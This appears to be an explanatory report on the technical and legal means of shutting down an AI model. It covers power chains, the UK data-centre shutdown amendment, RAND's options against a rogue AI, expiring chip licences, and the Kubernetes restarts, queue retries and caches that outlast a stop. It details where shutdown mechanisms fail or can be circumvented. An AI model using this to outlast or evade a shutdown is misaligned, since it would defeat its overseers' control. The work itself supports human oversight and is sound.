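The Japanese government announced a "cold shutdown state" on 16 December 2011, nine months after the chain reactions stopped. According to the IAEA, the government had defined that term specifically for this plant, and its definition differed from the agency's own. The three reactors still contain 880 tons of debris (Ida, *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup*, 2026). By October 2026, TEPCO had removed about 0.9 grams of it (Jiji Press, *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor*, 2026).

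### Residues in machines and in software

Stopping a machine can leave a capacitor charged, just as stopping an AI service can leave jobs in a queue or an agent's task half-finished in another company's system.

The energy left in an ordinary machine is easier to deal with because engineers can list its sources in advance. OSHA's model procedure lists the common ones in one sentence: capacitors, springs, raised parts, flywheels and various kinds of pressure. The energy is stored in parts shown on the machine's drawings, and a fitter can measure or block it on the spot. The operator of an AI service can make a similar list of its own queues and caches, but not of everything its agents might start elsewhere, because that depends on what users ask for and which outside systems the agents can reach.

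At Fukushima, engineers could predict the decay heat well, but hydrogen reached Unit 4 through a shared pipe, and the operators lost their instruments when they needed them most. A list of the energy sources that remain after shutdown is only as complete as the designers' knowledge of how the parts connect, and measuring those sources may require power. On a press or a cutting disc, a fitter with the drawings and a voltmeter can usually trace the connections and take the measurements.

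## Cutting electricity or chips to stop one AI model

An accelerator chip needs electricity as much as a press does, but in one respect it is easier to stop because it has no flywheel. When its supply fails, it stops computing within a fraction of a second, and the weights in its working memory soon fade because that memory holds data only while it has power. Cutting the electricity is therefore a reasonable first idea for stopping a model, but it is difficult to cut power to every chip that runs the model without also shutting down everything else on the same supply.

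### From the grid to the chip

Electricity passes through several stages on its way to an accelerator in a large data centre. Most of them exist to keep the chip running when something upstream fails:

1. **Grid connection.** Transformers lower the grid's high voltage. Many large sites have two connections, so that one damaged line does not black them out.
2. **Switchgear.** Cabinets of circuit breakers divide the power among the halls and cut off faulty branches, so that a short circuit in one hall does not stop the next.
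3. **Batteries.** An uninterruptible power supply takes over the moment the grid fails, usually for a few minutes.
4. **Generators.** Diesel engines start while the batteries carry the load, and they can run for as long as fuel arrives.
5. **Rack.** Each rack typically has two separate feeds, either of which can supply it alone. Converters then lower the voltage to roughly one volt for the chip.

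If someone opens the breaker at the grid connection to stop a model, the site's controls respond as they would to any power cut. The batteries take over, the generators start and the replicas keep answering requests. To stop the replicas, staff have to open breakers downstream of the batteries and generators, on both feeds.

The cutting disc's supply has the opposite design. It has two contactors in series, so either one can break the circuit, whereas a rack has two feeds in parallel, so either one can keep it going. Suppose that any switch has a 1 percent chance of failing to open, independently of the others. The disc keeps its power only if both contactors fail:

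0.01² = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

The rack keeps its power if either switch fails:

1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02, or 1 in 50.

If a model runs behind 40 such feeds, the chance that at least one stays live is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. This is not a great obstacle in a single building, where staff who know where the racks are can go back and pull the cables, but it gets worse with every building added.

### The emergency power-off button

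Some computer rooms have a red button that cuts all the power at once. In the United States, the rules for it are in Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, a model code that states and cities adopt into law. Designers can use the article's more flexible wiring rules if they meet certain conditions, including providing a way to disconnect the power. Designers who follow the code's ordinary wiring rules can leave the button out, and many do, because an accidental push can shut down the whole room.

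The control cuts power to the electronic equipment in the room, or in a marked zone of it. Any uninterruptible power supply in the room must also be shut off and its battery disconnected from its load. A similar control stops the room's own air conditioning and closes the duct dampers, which keeps smoke from spreading.

All this protects people in or near the room, especially firefighters, who may have to use water around electrical equipment. In the terms of the machinery standards, it is emergency switching off rather than an emergency stop. The button cuts power only to that room because the fire risk is limited to it. The article requires fire-resistant walls around the room, and firefighters there don't need the power off at a site in another state. The button would shut down the room's computers whether they were running a payroll system or a language model.

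### Why the power supply does not match the model

A breaker controls the machines in one place, but a model's replicas can run in many. The machines on one breaker are rarely exactly the ones running the model.

Stopping a widely used model such as Claude by cutting power would require a current list of the sites where it runs and someone able to shut off the power at each one.

Each site serves many customers. A general cloud site may host the systems of shops, banks and public services as well as many other AI models. Cutting power to a hall to stop one model also stops every other system running there.

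The work also moves. A load balancer regularly checks whether replicas respond, drops those that do not and sends their requests elsewhere. This is called failover. Suppose five equal sites share a model's traffic and each runs at 60 percent of its capacity. If k sites lose power, the load on each remaining site is 60 × 5 / (5 − k) percent:

| Sites without power | Load on each remaining site |
|---|---|
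| 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 150% |

Most users would notice nothing after the first cut. After the second, requests would begin to queue, and after the third the service would have to reject many of them. Even then, the model would produce as much output as two sites can generate.

Finally, cutting the power does not erase the model's weights, because solid-state drives and hard disks keep their contents without it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a single drive. When the power returns, a server that reads five gigabytes a second can reload the model in a little over three minutes. Operators commonly set servers to start automatically after an outage, whereas a machine does not restart by itself after an emergency stop.

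A Google Cloud outage on 29 March 2025 shows several of these effects. One of the three zones in the Columbus, Ohio region lost grid power. According to Google's incident report, the backup batteries failed and virtual machines in the zone went offline. Some disks there were also unavailable for a time. Engineers bypassed the failed equipment and restored power from generators about two hours later, but the disruption lasted about six hours. The outage was confined to that zone, and Google diverted traffic to other zones for services that did not depend on hardware there. Customers who had placed everything in the affected zone lost their service, but a model with replicas in another zone or region could have kept running.

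### A British proposal to shut down data centres

In 2026, some British politicians wanted the government to be able to order a shutdown anyway. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an addition to a cyber security bill. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists eleven co-sponsors, from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru as well as one independent.

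The clause would have allowed regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that they use or deploy. The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important network or information system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic risk" covered a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

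Data centre operators would have had to install the equipment needed to obey an order, provide a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, they could not have resumed operations until they had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. This restriction resembles the reset rule for emergency stops.

The main objection is collateral damage. According to Westminster Brief, the minister who introduced the bill in the House of Lords said that data centres support everything from NHS patient records to financial systems. In 2024, a criminal attack on one supplier, the NHS pathology company Synnovis, disrupted more than 11,000 outpatient appointments. Sobel put the direct cost at £32.7 million or more. Closing a large data centre could interrupt many such services at once. Since the clause counted large-scale disruption to essential services as a catastrophe,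 an order could cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

Defending the powers in the Commons on 16 June, Sobel said that they would be reserved for catastrophes and that one major AI-driven incident could cost far more than compliance (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). But by compliance he meant a small investment in equipment at a handful of sites. He did not estimate what a shutdown would cost the data centre's other customers.

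The clause allowed a narrower order against an AI system alone, but it did not require the minister to try that first. Most of its safeguards applied only after the minister had acted. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could have cancelled requirements or awarded compensation. Sobel told the Commons that any operator served with a direction could apply to the court immediately, but the text gave that right only when the government used its enforcement powers, such as closing premises or turning systems off itself.

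Sobel did not push the clause to a vote. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responding, said the bill already allowed the government to give directions to regulated organisations if a compromise of their systems threatened national security. A direction could require an organisation to "cease using and isolate an AI model". Isolating the model avoids most of the collateral damage, because a hospital or power company can disconnect from it while keeping its other systems running. It also achieves much less, since the model would remain available to everyone else.

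Lord Clement-Jones then proposed a revised version in the Lords, which UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes among the amendments tabled by 14 August. His version also put duties on AI providers, meaning anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale, and made breaches punishable by up to two years in prison. Adding providers addresses part of the mismatch described above, because a data centre operator can turn off only its own building, while a provider can withdraw its model from every site it controls.

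The UK government rejected the idea in September. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue*, quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reproduces a BBC report in which a spokesperson explained that blocking models in the UK would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar point about superintelligent systems built in the United States. The BBC noted that the proposal could still proceed through Parliament, but that the government's opposition made it unlikely to become law.

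The government's argument is strong against a model that attacks Britain from abroad, but weaker where the harm comes from a system running in a British data centre or one that British hospitals and power companies have connected to their own controls. A national shutdown could help in those cases even if the same model kept running in Virginia. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security*, Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, calls emergency powers over data centres a necessary safeguard but warns that they deal with only half of the security problem.

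The government then proposed its own AI measures. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports a 19 October amendment meant to help officials understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith's (2026) *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* describes a new government clause that would give officials broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

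### Extreme physical options

A government facing a dangerous model spread around the world might consider more drastic measures if its powers stop at the border. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who doubts that a worldwide cutoff is possible, examined three such measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He chose options that one actor could in principle carry out alone and quickly against a system that already posed an imminent and catastrophic threat.

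One option was a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon detonated far above the ground sends out a burst of radio energy that can induce damaging currents in power lines and electronics over a very large area. This would be a crude way to cut the power, because the pulse would hit hospitals, water pumps and telephone networks as well as data centres. A well-shielded data centre with its own generators might keep running.

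Another option was shutting down the global internet. This would cut off users, separate the model's replicas from one another, and disconnect the people trying to coordinate the response. But a data centre with power could keep running whatever was already inside it. In terms of the five meanings of "stopped", the shutdown would go some way towards making the model unreachable but would not end inference.

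The remaining option was to use specialised "tool AI", meaning AI built for a narrow task, to fight the rogue system. This does not require cutting power, but the tool AI must be capable enough to win and people must be able to control it.

Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), a summary of the study, reports that none of the three is a reliable solution and that each involves great uncertainty, severe collateral damage and major practical barriers. Vermeer calls his examination preliminary, and it covers a case where ordinary measures have already failed. It does not show that a company would struggle to switch off a model running only on servers it controls.

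### A licence that expires inside the chip

Another approach tries to make stopping AI chips more like cutting power to the press. Each chip would need a regularly renewed licence to keep working. The issuer could then stop chips in many buildings by refusing to renew their licences, without knowing where the breakers were.

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers set out a version of this in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. They were concerned more with enforcing export controls on advanced chips than with emergency stops. In outline, an expiring licence would work like this:

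1. The manufacturer builds a small security module into the chip, with a unique identity and a key for checking digital signatures.
2. The issuer signs a licence for that particular chip. The licence sets a limit, such as 30 days or a certain amount of computation.
3. The module checks the signature and counts down to the limit.
4. The owner obtains a new licence before the old one runs out.
5. If no valid licence arrives, the module slows the chip down or stops it.

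The chip can count its operating cycles, so it does not need a reliable clock. A chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second completes about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ of them in 30 days of continuous use, so a licence for that many cycles would last roughly a month. An idle chip would take longer to use up its allowance.

Like the safety relay on the cutting disc, this design stops when a signal is missing, so it does not depend on a stop command getting through. Some software services use leases that lapse in a similar way. With a chip licence, however, the hardware would enforce the limit, so replacing the server's software should not get round it.

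Letting licences expire would be a slow way to stop chips in an emergency, however. Suppose all licences last 30 days, the chips run continuously and their renewal dates are spread evenly. If the issuer stops renewing today, half the chips will still be running in 15 days, and the last will stop in 30. One-hour licences would stop them all within an hour, but any failure of the licensing service lasting more than an hour would also stop every chip that depended on it. Data centre engineers spend heavily on batteries and generators to avoid that kind of shared failure.

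Existing chips without the module are a further problem. If total computing capacity doubled every year and every new chip had the module, chips without it would make up half of the total after one year and an eighth after three. This is the best reply to the objection, and it may be enough for controlling very large training runs. It is less convincing for stopping inference, because the number of old chips would fall only as they wore out. Serving a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the remaining eighth could be more than enough to keep one model running.

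Countries would also have to agree on who issues the licences. A government is unlikely to run its hospitals or armed forces on chips that a rival can turn off, and it might buy chips without the module or make its own. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, over suspected security risks in a chip designed for the Chinese market. British MPs had similar fears about Chinese equipment. According to Hansard, Graeme Downie warned in the debate on Sobel's clause that manufacturers could use remote updates to disable the communication modules in vehicles, cranes and medical devices. He also gave the example of John Deere, the American manufacturer, which remotely locked more than two dozen of its tractors when Russians tried to take them from Ukraine to Chechnya in 2022.

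Supporters can reply that only a few companies design and manufacture the most advanced chips, so a small group of countries could cover most of the supply. Those countries could also share control. If a renewal needed signatures from any three of five countries, no single country could stop the chips, even in an emergency, but any three could by refusing to sign.

The licensing system would itself be an attractive target. An attacker could steal the signing key and issue licences to chips that were supposed to stop, or block renewals to shut down chips that were supposed to run. Dividing the key among several holders makes theft harder but gives an attacker more places to block a renewal. Someone with physical possession of a chip could also try to tamper with the module. In August 2025, David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, rejected all kill switches in chips because a built-in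 control creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. CNAS replies that the technology is not entirely new, since many chips already contain secure modules that check whether their software is genuine. Those modules show that such checks are feasible, but an attacker has much more to gain from a module that can disable a large part of the world's AI capacity.

Lawmakers have since considered other controls. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, focused on verifying where exported chips are rather than making them expire. Sobel's 2026 amendment would have required data centres to have the "technical infrastructure" to carry out a shutdown, but it did not mention chips.

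Even a secure and widely adopted licence would apply to a chip, not a model. To stop one model, the issuer would have to know which chips were running it, and the operator could move it to other chips before the licences on the original ones ran out. Refusing licences to every chip that might run the model would also stop all the other models on those chips. A licence could name a permitted model, but the chip would then have to identify that model reliably, even after someone had slightly altered its weights. Without such a check, the issuer would depend on the operator to say where the model was running, and an operator willing to do that could shut down the replicas itself.

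## Ending processes, replicas, queued jobs and cached answers

An operator can stop a model on its own servers without cutting the power. Software starts every replica and can also end it, usually within a minute or so. But several layers of software start work for the model, and when the operator ends something in one layer, another layer may start it again. The innermost layer is the process, a running program together with its memory.

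### One process

A replica on a single machine usually consists of one main process and a few helper processes, such as one for each accelerator chip. On Linux, the operating system of most AI servers, an operator ends a process by sending it a signal, which is a short numbered message. The kernel, the core of the operating system, delivers the signal.

The usual first choice for ending a process is the termination signal, SIGTERM. The manual for the GNU C library, which many Linux programs use, describes it as the normal way to "politely ask a program to terminate". By default the process ends, but a program can catch the signal and tidy up first, which for a replica may mean finishing the answers it is generating. A program can also block or ignore the signal, so sending SIGTERM doesn't guarantee that the process will end.

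According to *signal(7)* in the Linux man-pages, no process can catch, block or ignore the kill signal, SIGKILL. The kernel stops running the program's instructions, so the signal works even if the program is stuck in a loop or full of errors. Safe torque off likewise works even if the motor controller is faulty. GNU recommends SIGKILL only as a last resort, because it gives the process no time to clean up, and considers it an operating system bug if a process survives. However, a Linux process can survive for a while if it is waiting inside the kernel for a device that does not respond, such as a hung disk. It ends when the wait does, or when someone restarts the machine.

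A process cannot block or ignore SIGSTOP either, but the signal only pauses it. The process keeps its memory, including any weights it has loaded, and a later signal resumes it where it left off. This resembles a category 2 stop, in which the machine stands still with its power on.

When a process ends, the kernel takes back its memory, and the accelerator's driver frees the chip memory that held the weights. The kernel also closes the process's files and network connections, so a user who is receiving an answer sees the text stop. The weights on disk remain. Some output may still leave the machine afterwards. According to the Linux man-pages' *_exit(3)*, closing a file can involve waiting for pending output, and systems differ in whether they cancel it.

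Ending a process does not end its children, the processes it started. Init, the first process on the machine, adopts them unless another process has registered to do so. For example, if a replica starts a small program to extract the text from an uploaded PDF and the operator then kills the replica, the program keeps running even though nobody is waiting for the text. The operator can signal a whole group of processes at once, but this misses any child that has left the group. A child also inherits its parent's treatment of signals, so if the parent ignored SIGTERM, the child does too.

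Containers solve most of this problem. A container is a set of processes that the kernel keeps apart from the rest of the machine. Its first process takes the place of init, and when that process ends, the kernel kills all the others in the container. However, the kernel does not apply SIGTERM's default action to this first process. If the program has no code to handle SIGTERM, the signal has no effect and only SIGKILL will end the process.

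### Why killed replicas come back

Large services usually use an orchestrator to start and stop processes automatically, most often Kubernetes, an open-source system that originated at Google. The smallest unit Kubernetes starts is a pod, which is one or more containers running together on one machine. If a model fits on a single machine, one pod is one replica.

The operator declares how many replicas should run. Kubernetes repeatedly compares this number with the actual count and starts or ends pods until the two match. According to *ReplicaSet* in the Kubernetes documentation, Kubernetes replaces pods that someone deletes or that end "for any reason". It therefore also replaces a replica that an operator killed because its output was dangerous.

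If a process dies but its pod remains, the kubelet, a program that Kubernetes runs on every machine, restarts the container on the same machine. The first restart is immediate. If the container keeps dying, the kubelet waits 10 seconds before the next attempt and doubles the wait each time, up to five minutes. Someone who killed the process every time it came back would keep it down for a total of 310 seconds over the first five waits (10 + 20 + 40 + 80 + 160), and would then have to kill it again about every five minutes. If the whole pod disappears, Kubernetes creates a new one, possibly on another machine.

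Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* sets out what happens when an operator deletes a pod:

1. Kubernetes marks the pod as terminating and sets a deadline, by default 30 seconds away. This interval is the grace period.
2. The kubelet runs any clean-up command that the operator has defined, then has SIGTERM sent to the first process in each container.
3. Meanwhile, load balancers stop giving the pod ordinary new requests, and it can finish the ones it already has.
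4. At the deadline, any process still running receives SIGKILL.
5. Kubernetes removes the pod from its records.

If the kubelet restarts during the grace period, the full period begins again. Operators can also change its length. At 50 tokens a second, a replica takes 10 seconds to write a 500-token summary, well within the default 30 seconds. A 5,000-token report takes 100 seconds, so a replica that had just started one would write only about 1,500 tokens before the period ended. An operator who wants long answers to finish during routine updates will set a grace period of several minutes, and an ordinary deletion in an emergency will then take that long too.

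Kubernetes starts replacing a deleted pod before the old one has finished shutting down. If the operator has declared three replicas and deletes one, Kubernetes stops counting that pod as soon as its termination begins, finds only two, and creates another. For up to 30 seconds there are four pods. Deleting the pod gains the operator only a delay, because the new pod can answer requests once it has loaded the weights, which may take minutes for a large model.

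Setting the declared number of replicas to zero works, because Kubernetes then ends every pod and does not replace them. This is the closest equivalent to an emergency stop button that latches, since the replicas stay off until something changes the number again. ISO's standard requires a person to reset the button by hand, but in a Kubernetes cluster, which is a group of machines under common control, other software may change the number.

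An autoscaler adjusts the number of replicas to the load, so it may restart a service that has been set to zero replicas. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* explains that the standard autoscaler stops adjusting a service whose declared number of replicas is zero, provided that the autoscaler's own minimum is above zero. Custom Pod Autoscaler's *Scaling To and From Zero*, which documents a framework for building autoscalers, describes how a minimum of zero allows the autoscaler to take a service down to zero and bring it back up. The next burst of requests may therefore restart such a service.

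Many companies also keep the settings for their services in a code repository and use a tool to make the cluster match it. One such tool, Argo CD, has a self-heal option that tries to restore the recorded settings after five seconds by default. If the repository specifies ten replicas, an operator who enters zero by hand may have only a few seconds before the tool changes it back. To keep the number at zero, the operator has to edit the repository or turn the tool off. Even without such a tool, a colleague who applies an old settings file for an unrelated reason will restore the replica count in that file.

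Deleting the component that counts the replicas may also fail to stop them. In most services, a higher-level object called a Deployment manages that component and will create a new one. An operator can also delete only the counting component, which leaves its pods running with nothing managing them.

Blocking requests at the gateway is an even weaker measure. The autoscaler removes replicas when load falls, but by default it first takes the past five minutes into account, and it never goes below its minimum. If that minimum is three, three copies of the model stay loaded and ready.

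Each of these commands applies to only one cluster. A company that serves a model from 12 clusters has to set the number of replicas to zero in each one, and if another company runs some of the clusters, the first has to ask the other to do this.

### Machines that Kubernetes cannot reach

When Kubernetes orders a replica deleted, the kubelet on that replica's machine has to carry out the order. If the machine loses its network connection to the rest of Kubernetes, the order does not arrive and the replica keeps running.

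The blog post *Debugging Forever Terminating Pods in Kubernetes* (gangmuk, 2025) describes this happening to a served copy of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. The delete command printed "deleted" and then hung. Kubernetes had accepted the request and was waiting for a confirmation that the machine could not send. In the end, gangmuk removed the pod by force.

Forced deletion removes a pod from Kubernetes' records without waiting for confirmation that it has stopped. According to the warning in *kubectl delete*, this "can leave those processes running until the node detects the deletion" (a node is one machine in the cluster). An older version of the command, shown in a Red Hat bug report, warned that the resource "may continue to run on the cluster indefinitely". In that report, the pod then disappeared from the list, as it would have after a successful stop.

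Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* covers services whose replicas, called pods, each have a fixed identity. It explains that an operator who force-deletes a pod is asserting that the pod will never contact the others again. If the operator is wrong, the old pod and its replacement can run at the same time under the same name and may corrupt shared data. If the machine is definitely dead, the page recommends removing the machine itself from the records instead. If only the network has failed, it recommends repairing the network or waiting, because the kubelet will complete the deletion once it reconnects.

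Waiting is acceptable for keeping a database consistent but less so for stopping a model, because a machine that has lost contact with Kubernetes may still be connected to users or to a queue. The operator can then cut the machine's power or ask the cloud provider to shut it down. Cutting power suits this case far better than shutting down a whole model, because the target is a single machine in a known place.

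Turning off Kubernetes does not stop the replicas either. Pods keep running while the kubelet is off, and they would also keep running without the central software that counts them. Cutting a press's motor power can leave its controller on, whereas turning off Kubernetes can leave the replicas running with nobody able to use it to stop them.

### Jobs that survive their workers

Setting the number of replicas to zero does not affect jobs in a separate queue. Amazon's Simple Queue Service (SQS), which many cloud applications use, illustrates what happens to a job when its worker stops before finishing it.

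According to AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout*, a job stays in the queue when a worker takes it, but other workers can't see it for a limited time, 30 seconds by default. If the worker finishes in time, it deletes the job. Otherwise the job becomes visible again and any worker can take it.

Suppose a job consists of having a model summarise one document, which takes 20 seconds, and the operator kills the worker partway through:

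| Time | Event | Job in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Worker A takes the job | Hidden |
| 12 s | The operator kills worker A | Hidden |
| 30 s | The visibility timeout ends | Visible |
| 31 s | Worker B takes the job and starts from the beginning | Hidden |
| 51 s | Worker B finishes and deletes the job | Gone |

Worker B may be a replacement that the orchestrator started, or it may have already been running in another building. If the operator killed every worker and prevented replacements, the job would wait in the queue and start when someone turned the service back on. Between 12 and 30 seconds, no process is working on the job and the queue will not give it to any worker, so an operator could easily and mistakenly conclude that it is gone.

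This behaviour is deliberate. A queue service cannot tell a dead worker from a slow one, because neither has confirmed that its job is done. If the service deleted each job when handing it out, every crash would lose a job. Deleting a job only after confirmation avoids that loss, but sometimes the job runs twice. Engineers call this at-least-once delivery, and they usually choose it because customers mind a missing result more than a duplicate. However, it makes the work harder to stop. If worker A had sent an email eight seconds into the job, worker B would send it again.

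A queued job can run more than once even if nobody kills a process. AWS's *Processing messages in a timely manner in Amazon SQS* describes a job that takes 10 seconds but has a timeout of two seconds, so a second worker receives it while the first is still running it. If enough workers are free, others could take the same job after four, six and eight seconds, and five workers might be running it before the first finishes.

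A long timeout avoids this but delays the job's return. SQS allows a timeout of up to 12 hours from the moment a worker first receives the job. If the operator kills a worker one hour into a 12-hour timeout, the job stays hidden for another 11 hours and then reappears, perhaps after the staff who dealt with the incident have gone home.

A job that never succeeds can keep coming back. According to KodeKloud's *SQS Settings demo*, a training guide, the queue keeps jobs for four days by default and for 14 at most. With a 30-second timeout and a worker that dies every time, four days leave room for

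4 × 86,400 / 30 = 11,520 attempts.

Engineers can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts, after which the job moves to a dead-letter queue for inspection. Five failed attempts would take about two and a half minutes. But the job still exists in the dead-letter queue, and someone who assumes an outage caused the failures may send the whole batch back to run.

Timers add jobs that no worker has seen yet. KodeKloud's *AWS Certified Developer* describes delay queues, which hold back a new job for a set time. In SQS the delay is at most 15 minutes. A schedule, such as one an application uses to request a report every night at two, has no such limit and will keep adding jobs until someone removes it. Kubernetes has its own scheduler for recurring jobs. If someone pauses it, a job that missed its time may start immediately when the pause ends.

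The operator can delete all the queued jobs by purging the queue, which takes up to a minute in SQS. The queue will fill up again if applications are still submitting work, so the operator should first stop accepting new jobs and cancel the schedules. Workers that have already taken a job will finish it even after the purge, so the operator has to stop them as well. Unlike setting replicas to zero, purging loses customers' work, and they may have no record of having submitted it. An operator who is unsure whether the emergency is real will probably prefer to stop the workers and leave the queue alone, accepting that the jobs will resume when the workers do.

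AI companies run their own queues for bulk work. Customers upload a file of requests, and the company processes it when it has spare capacity, usually at half price. In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each allowed a batch 24 hours to finish, and Google allowed 48 for its Gemini models. Requests not processed by then expired. Customers could cancel a batch earlier, but according to OpenAI's documentation, the cancellation could take up to 10 minutes, and the customer still received any answers that were ready by then. Anthropic kept a batch's results available for 29 days after the batch was created.

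Under these limits, if a company stops accepting batches and does nothing else, its own queue should be empty of old work within one or two days. It cannot assume the same of its customers' queues, because a customer's program that receives an error from the model will typically wait and try again, and may hold the request in a queue such as SQS for days.

### Answers that need no model

An application with a response cache stores finished answers. When a request arrives, the application turns the text into a short key and looks it up in the cache. If it finds an answer that has not expired, it returns that answer without contacting the model. Otherwise, it sends the request to the model and caches the reply.

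Suppose a shop's help page receives 1,000 questions an hour, and 300 of them match questions already in the cache. After the model stops, 700 customers an hour see an error and 300 receive an answer that looks the same as before. Some caches also match similar questions, so a customer who asks something the model was never asked can still receive its old answer to a similar question.

How long this continues depends on the expiry time. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, offers a gateway for AI services that can cache responses. In late 2025, its customers could choose to keep responses cached for between 60 seconds and one month. Redis, a database that many programmers use for caching, keeps entries indefinitely unless the application sets an expiry time, although it can be configured to discard entries when memory runs short.

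A shutdown may also cause a cache to return expired answers. Web caches support a setting, stale-if-error, that lets them return an expired copy for a certain period if the server behind them reports an error. The setting is meant to hide short outages from visitors, but stopping a model on purpose produces the same errors as a crash, so the cache hides the shutdown too.

Whether cached answers matter after a shutdown depends on why the operator stopped the model. Cached text cannot respond to new circumstances or call a tool, so it poses little risk if the concern was what the model might do next. If the model had been giving patients the wrong dose of a medicine, the operator would need to remove the cached answers, which requires knowing where they are. The model's developer can clear its own caches but has no access to those in its customers' applications.

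Prompt caches hold the replicas' intermediate results, which are useless without the model. An operator who wants the model's output to stop can therefore ignore them, though they may matter for customers' privacy. In late 2025, Anthropic kept these results for five minutes after their last use, or for an hour at a higher price. OpenAI usually discarded them after five to ten minutes without use and within an hour at most, though some models had an option to keep them for up to 24 hours.

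### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop faulty software on its own servers and lost more than $460 million. The software was ordinary trading code with no AI. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order, reconstructs what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

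Knight's order router ran on eight servers and split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders for the stock exchanges. The servers still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to send child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders even when the parent order was complete.

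In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and no colleague checked the work. On the morning of the launch, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

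When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt at a fix, the team removed the new code from the seven working servers. This made the old code active on those servers too, so more parent orders set off Power Peg.

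The router produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 parent orders, or about 19,000 trades per order and nearly 1,500 a second. When it stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own and would have to obtain. Stopping the router did not cancel any of these trades. The loss came from the positions that remained, much as a raised load remains a hazard after the motor has stopped.

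Knight owned all eight servers, so it had no copies to stop in other companies' data centres and could have disconnected the router from the market in the first minute. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that exceeded their loss limits. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which SEC (2013) describes as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

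The worker at the cutting disc presses the button without knowing what has gone wrong. Knight's team tried to find the fault first, and its fix wrongly assumed that the newest code was to blame. Running the software on eight servers made this mistake easier, because one server differed from the other seven and the fix spread its fault to them. But most of the damage seems to have come from leaving the router connected, and a company that serves an AI model from a single cluster could make the same mistake.

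### Commands, restarts and remnants

The times below are defaults or limits from the systems described above, and other products have different ones.

| Layer | What ends it | What can restart it | How long a remnant can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | SIGKILL | The kubelet, at once or after a wait of up to 5 minutes | Child processes outside a container: no limit |
| Replica | Setting the declared number to zero in every cluster | An autoscaler with a minimum of zero, a tool such as Argo CD, or an old settings file | 30 seconds by default; on an unreachable machine, until it reconnects or loses power |
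| Job whose worker has died | Purging the queue | The end of the visibility timeout | Hidden for 30 seconds by default, 12 hours at most |
| Job waiting in a queue | Purging the queue | Any free worker | 4 days by default, 14 at most |
| Scheduled job | Deleting the schedule | The next scheduled time | No limit |
| Batch at an AI company | Cancelling the batch | The customer, by submitting it again | 24 to 48 hours; finished results for up to 29 days |
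| Response cache | Purging the stored answers | New answers, once the model runs again | 1 minute to 1 month at Cloudflare; no limit if nobody sets one |
| Prompt cache | Expiry, or clearing the memory that holds it | The next prompt, once the model runs again | 5 minutes to 24 hours, with no output unless the model runs |

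## How to tell that a distributed system has stopped

After setting every cluster to zero replicas and purging every queue, an operator still has to check whether the model has stopped. A speed sensor shows whether the cutting disc has stopped. A service spread over many machines has no such sensor, so the operator depends on messages from the machines, and these messages can arrive late or not at all.

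### A silent machine

Suppose a controller in London sends a query to a machine in Virginia every few seconds, and the replies stop. The missing replies don't show whether the machine has crashed, is overloaded and about to reply in a minute, or is running normally behind a broken network link, like the Llama 3 replica that would not disappear from its Kubernetes cluster.

Silence from a machine does not prove that it has crashed, because real networks do not guarantee a reply within a fixed time. If every working machine always replied within two seconds, three seconds of silence would prove a crash. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, describes a much longer delay at the software host GitHub, where the network held up data packets for about 90 seconds.

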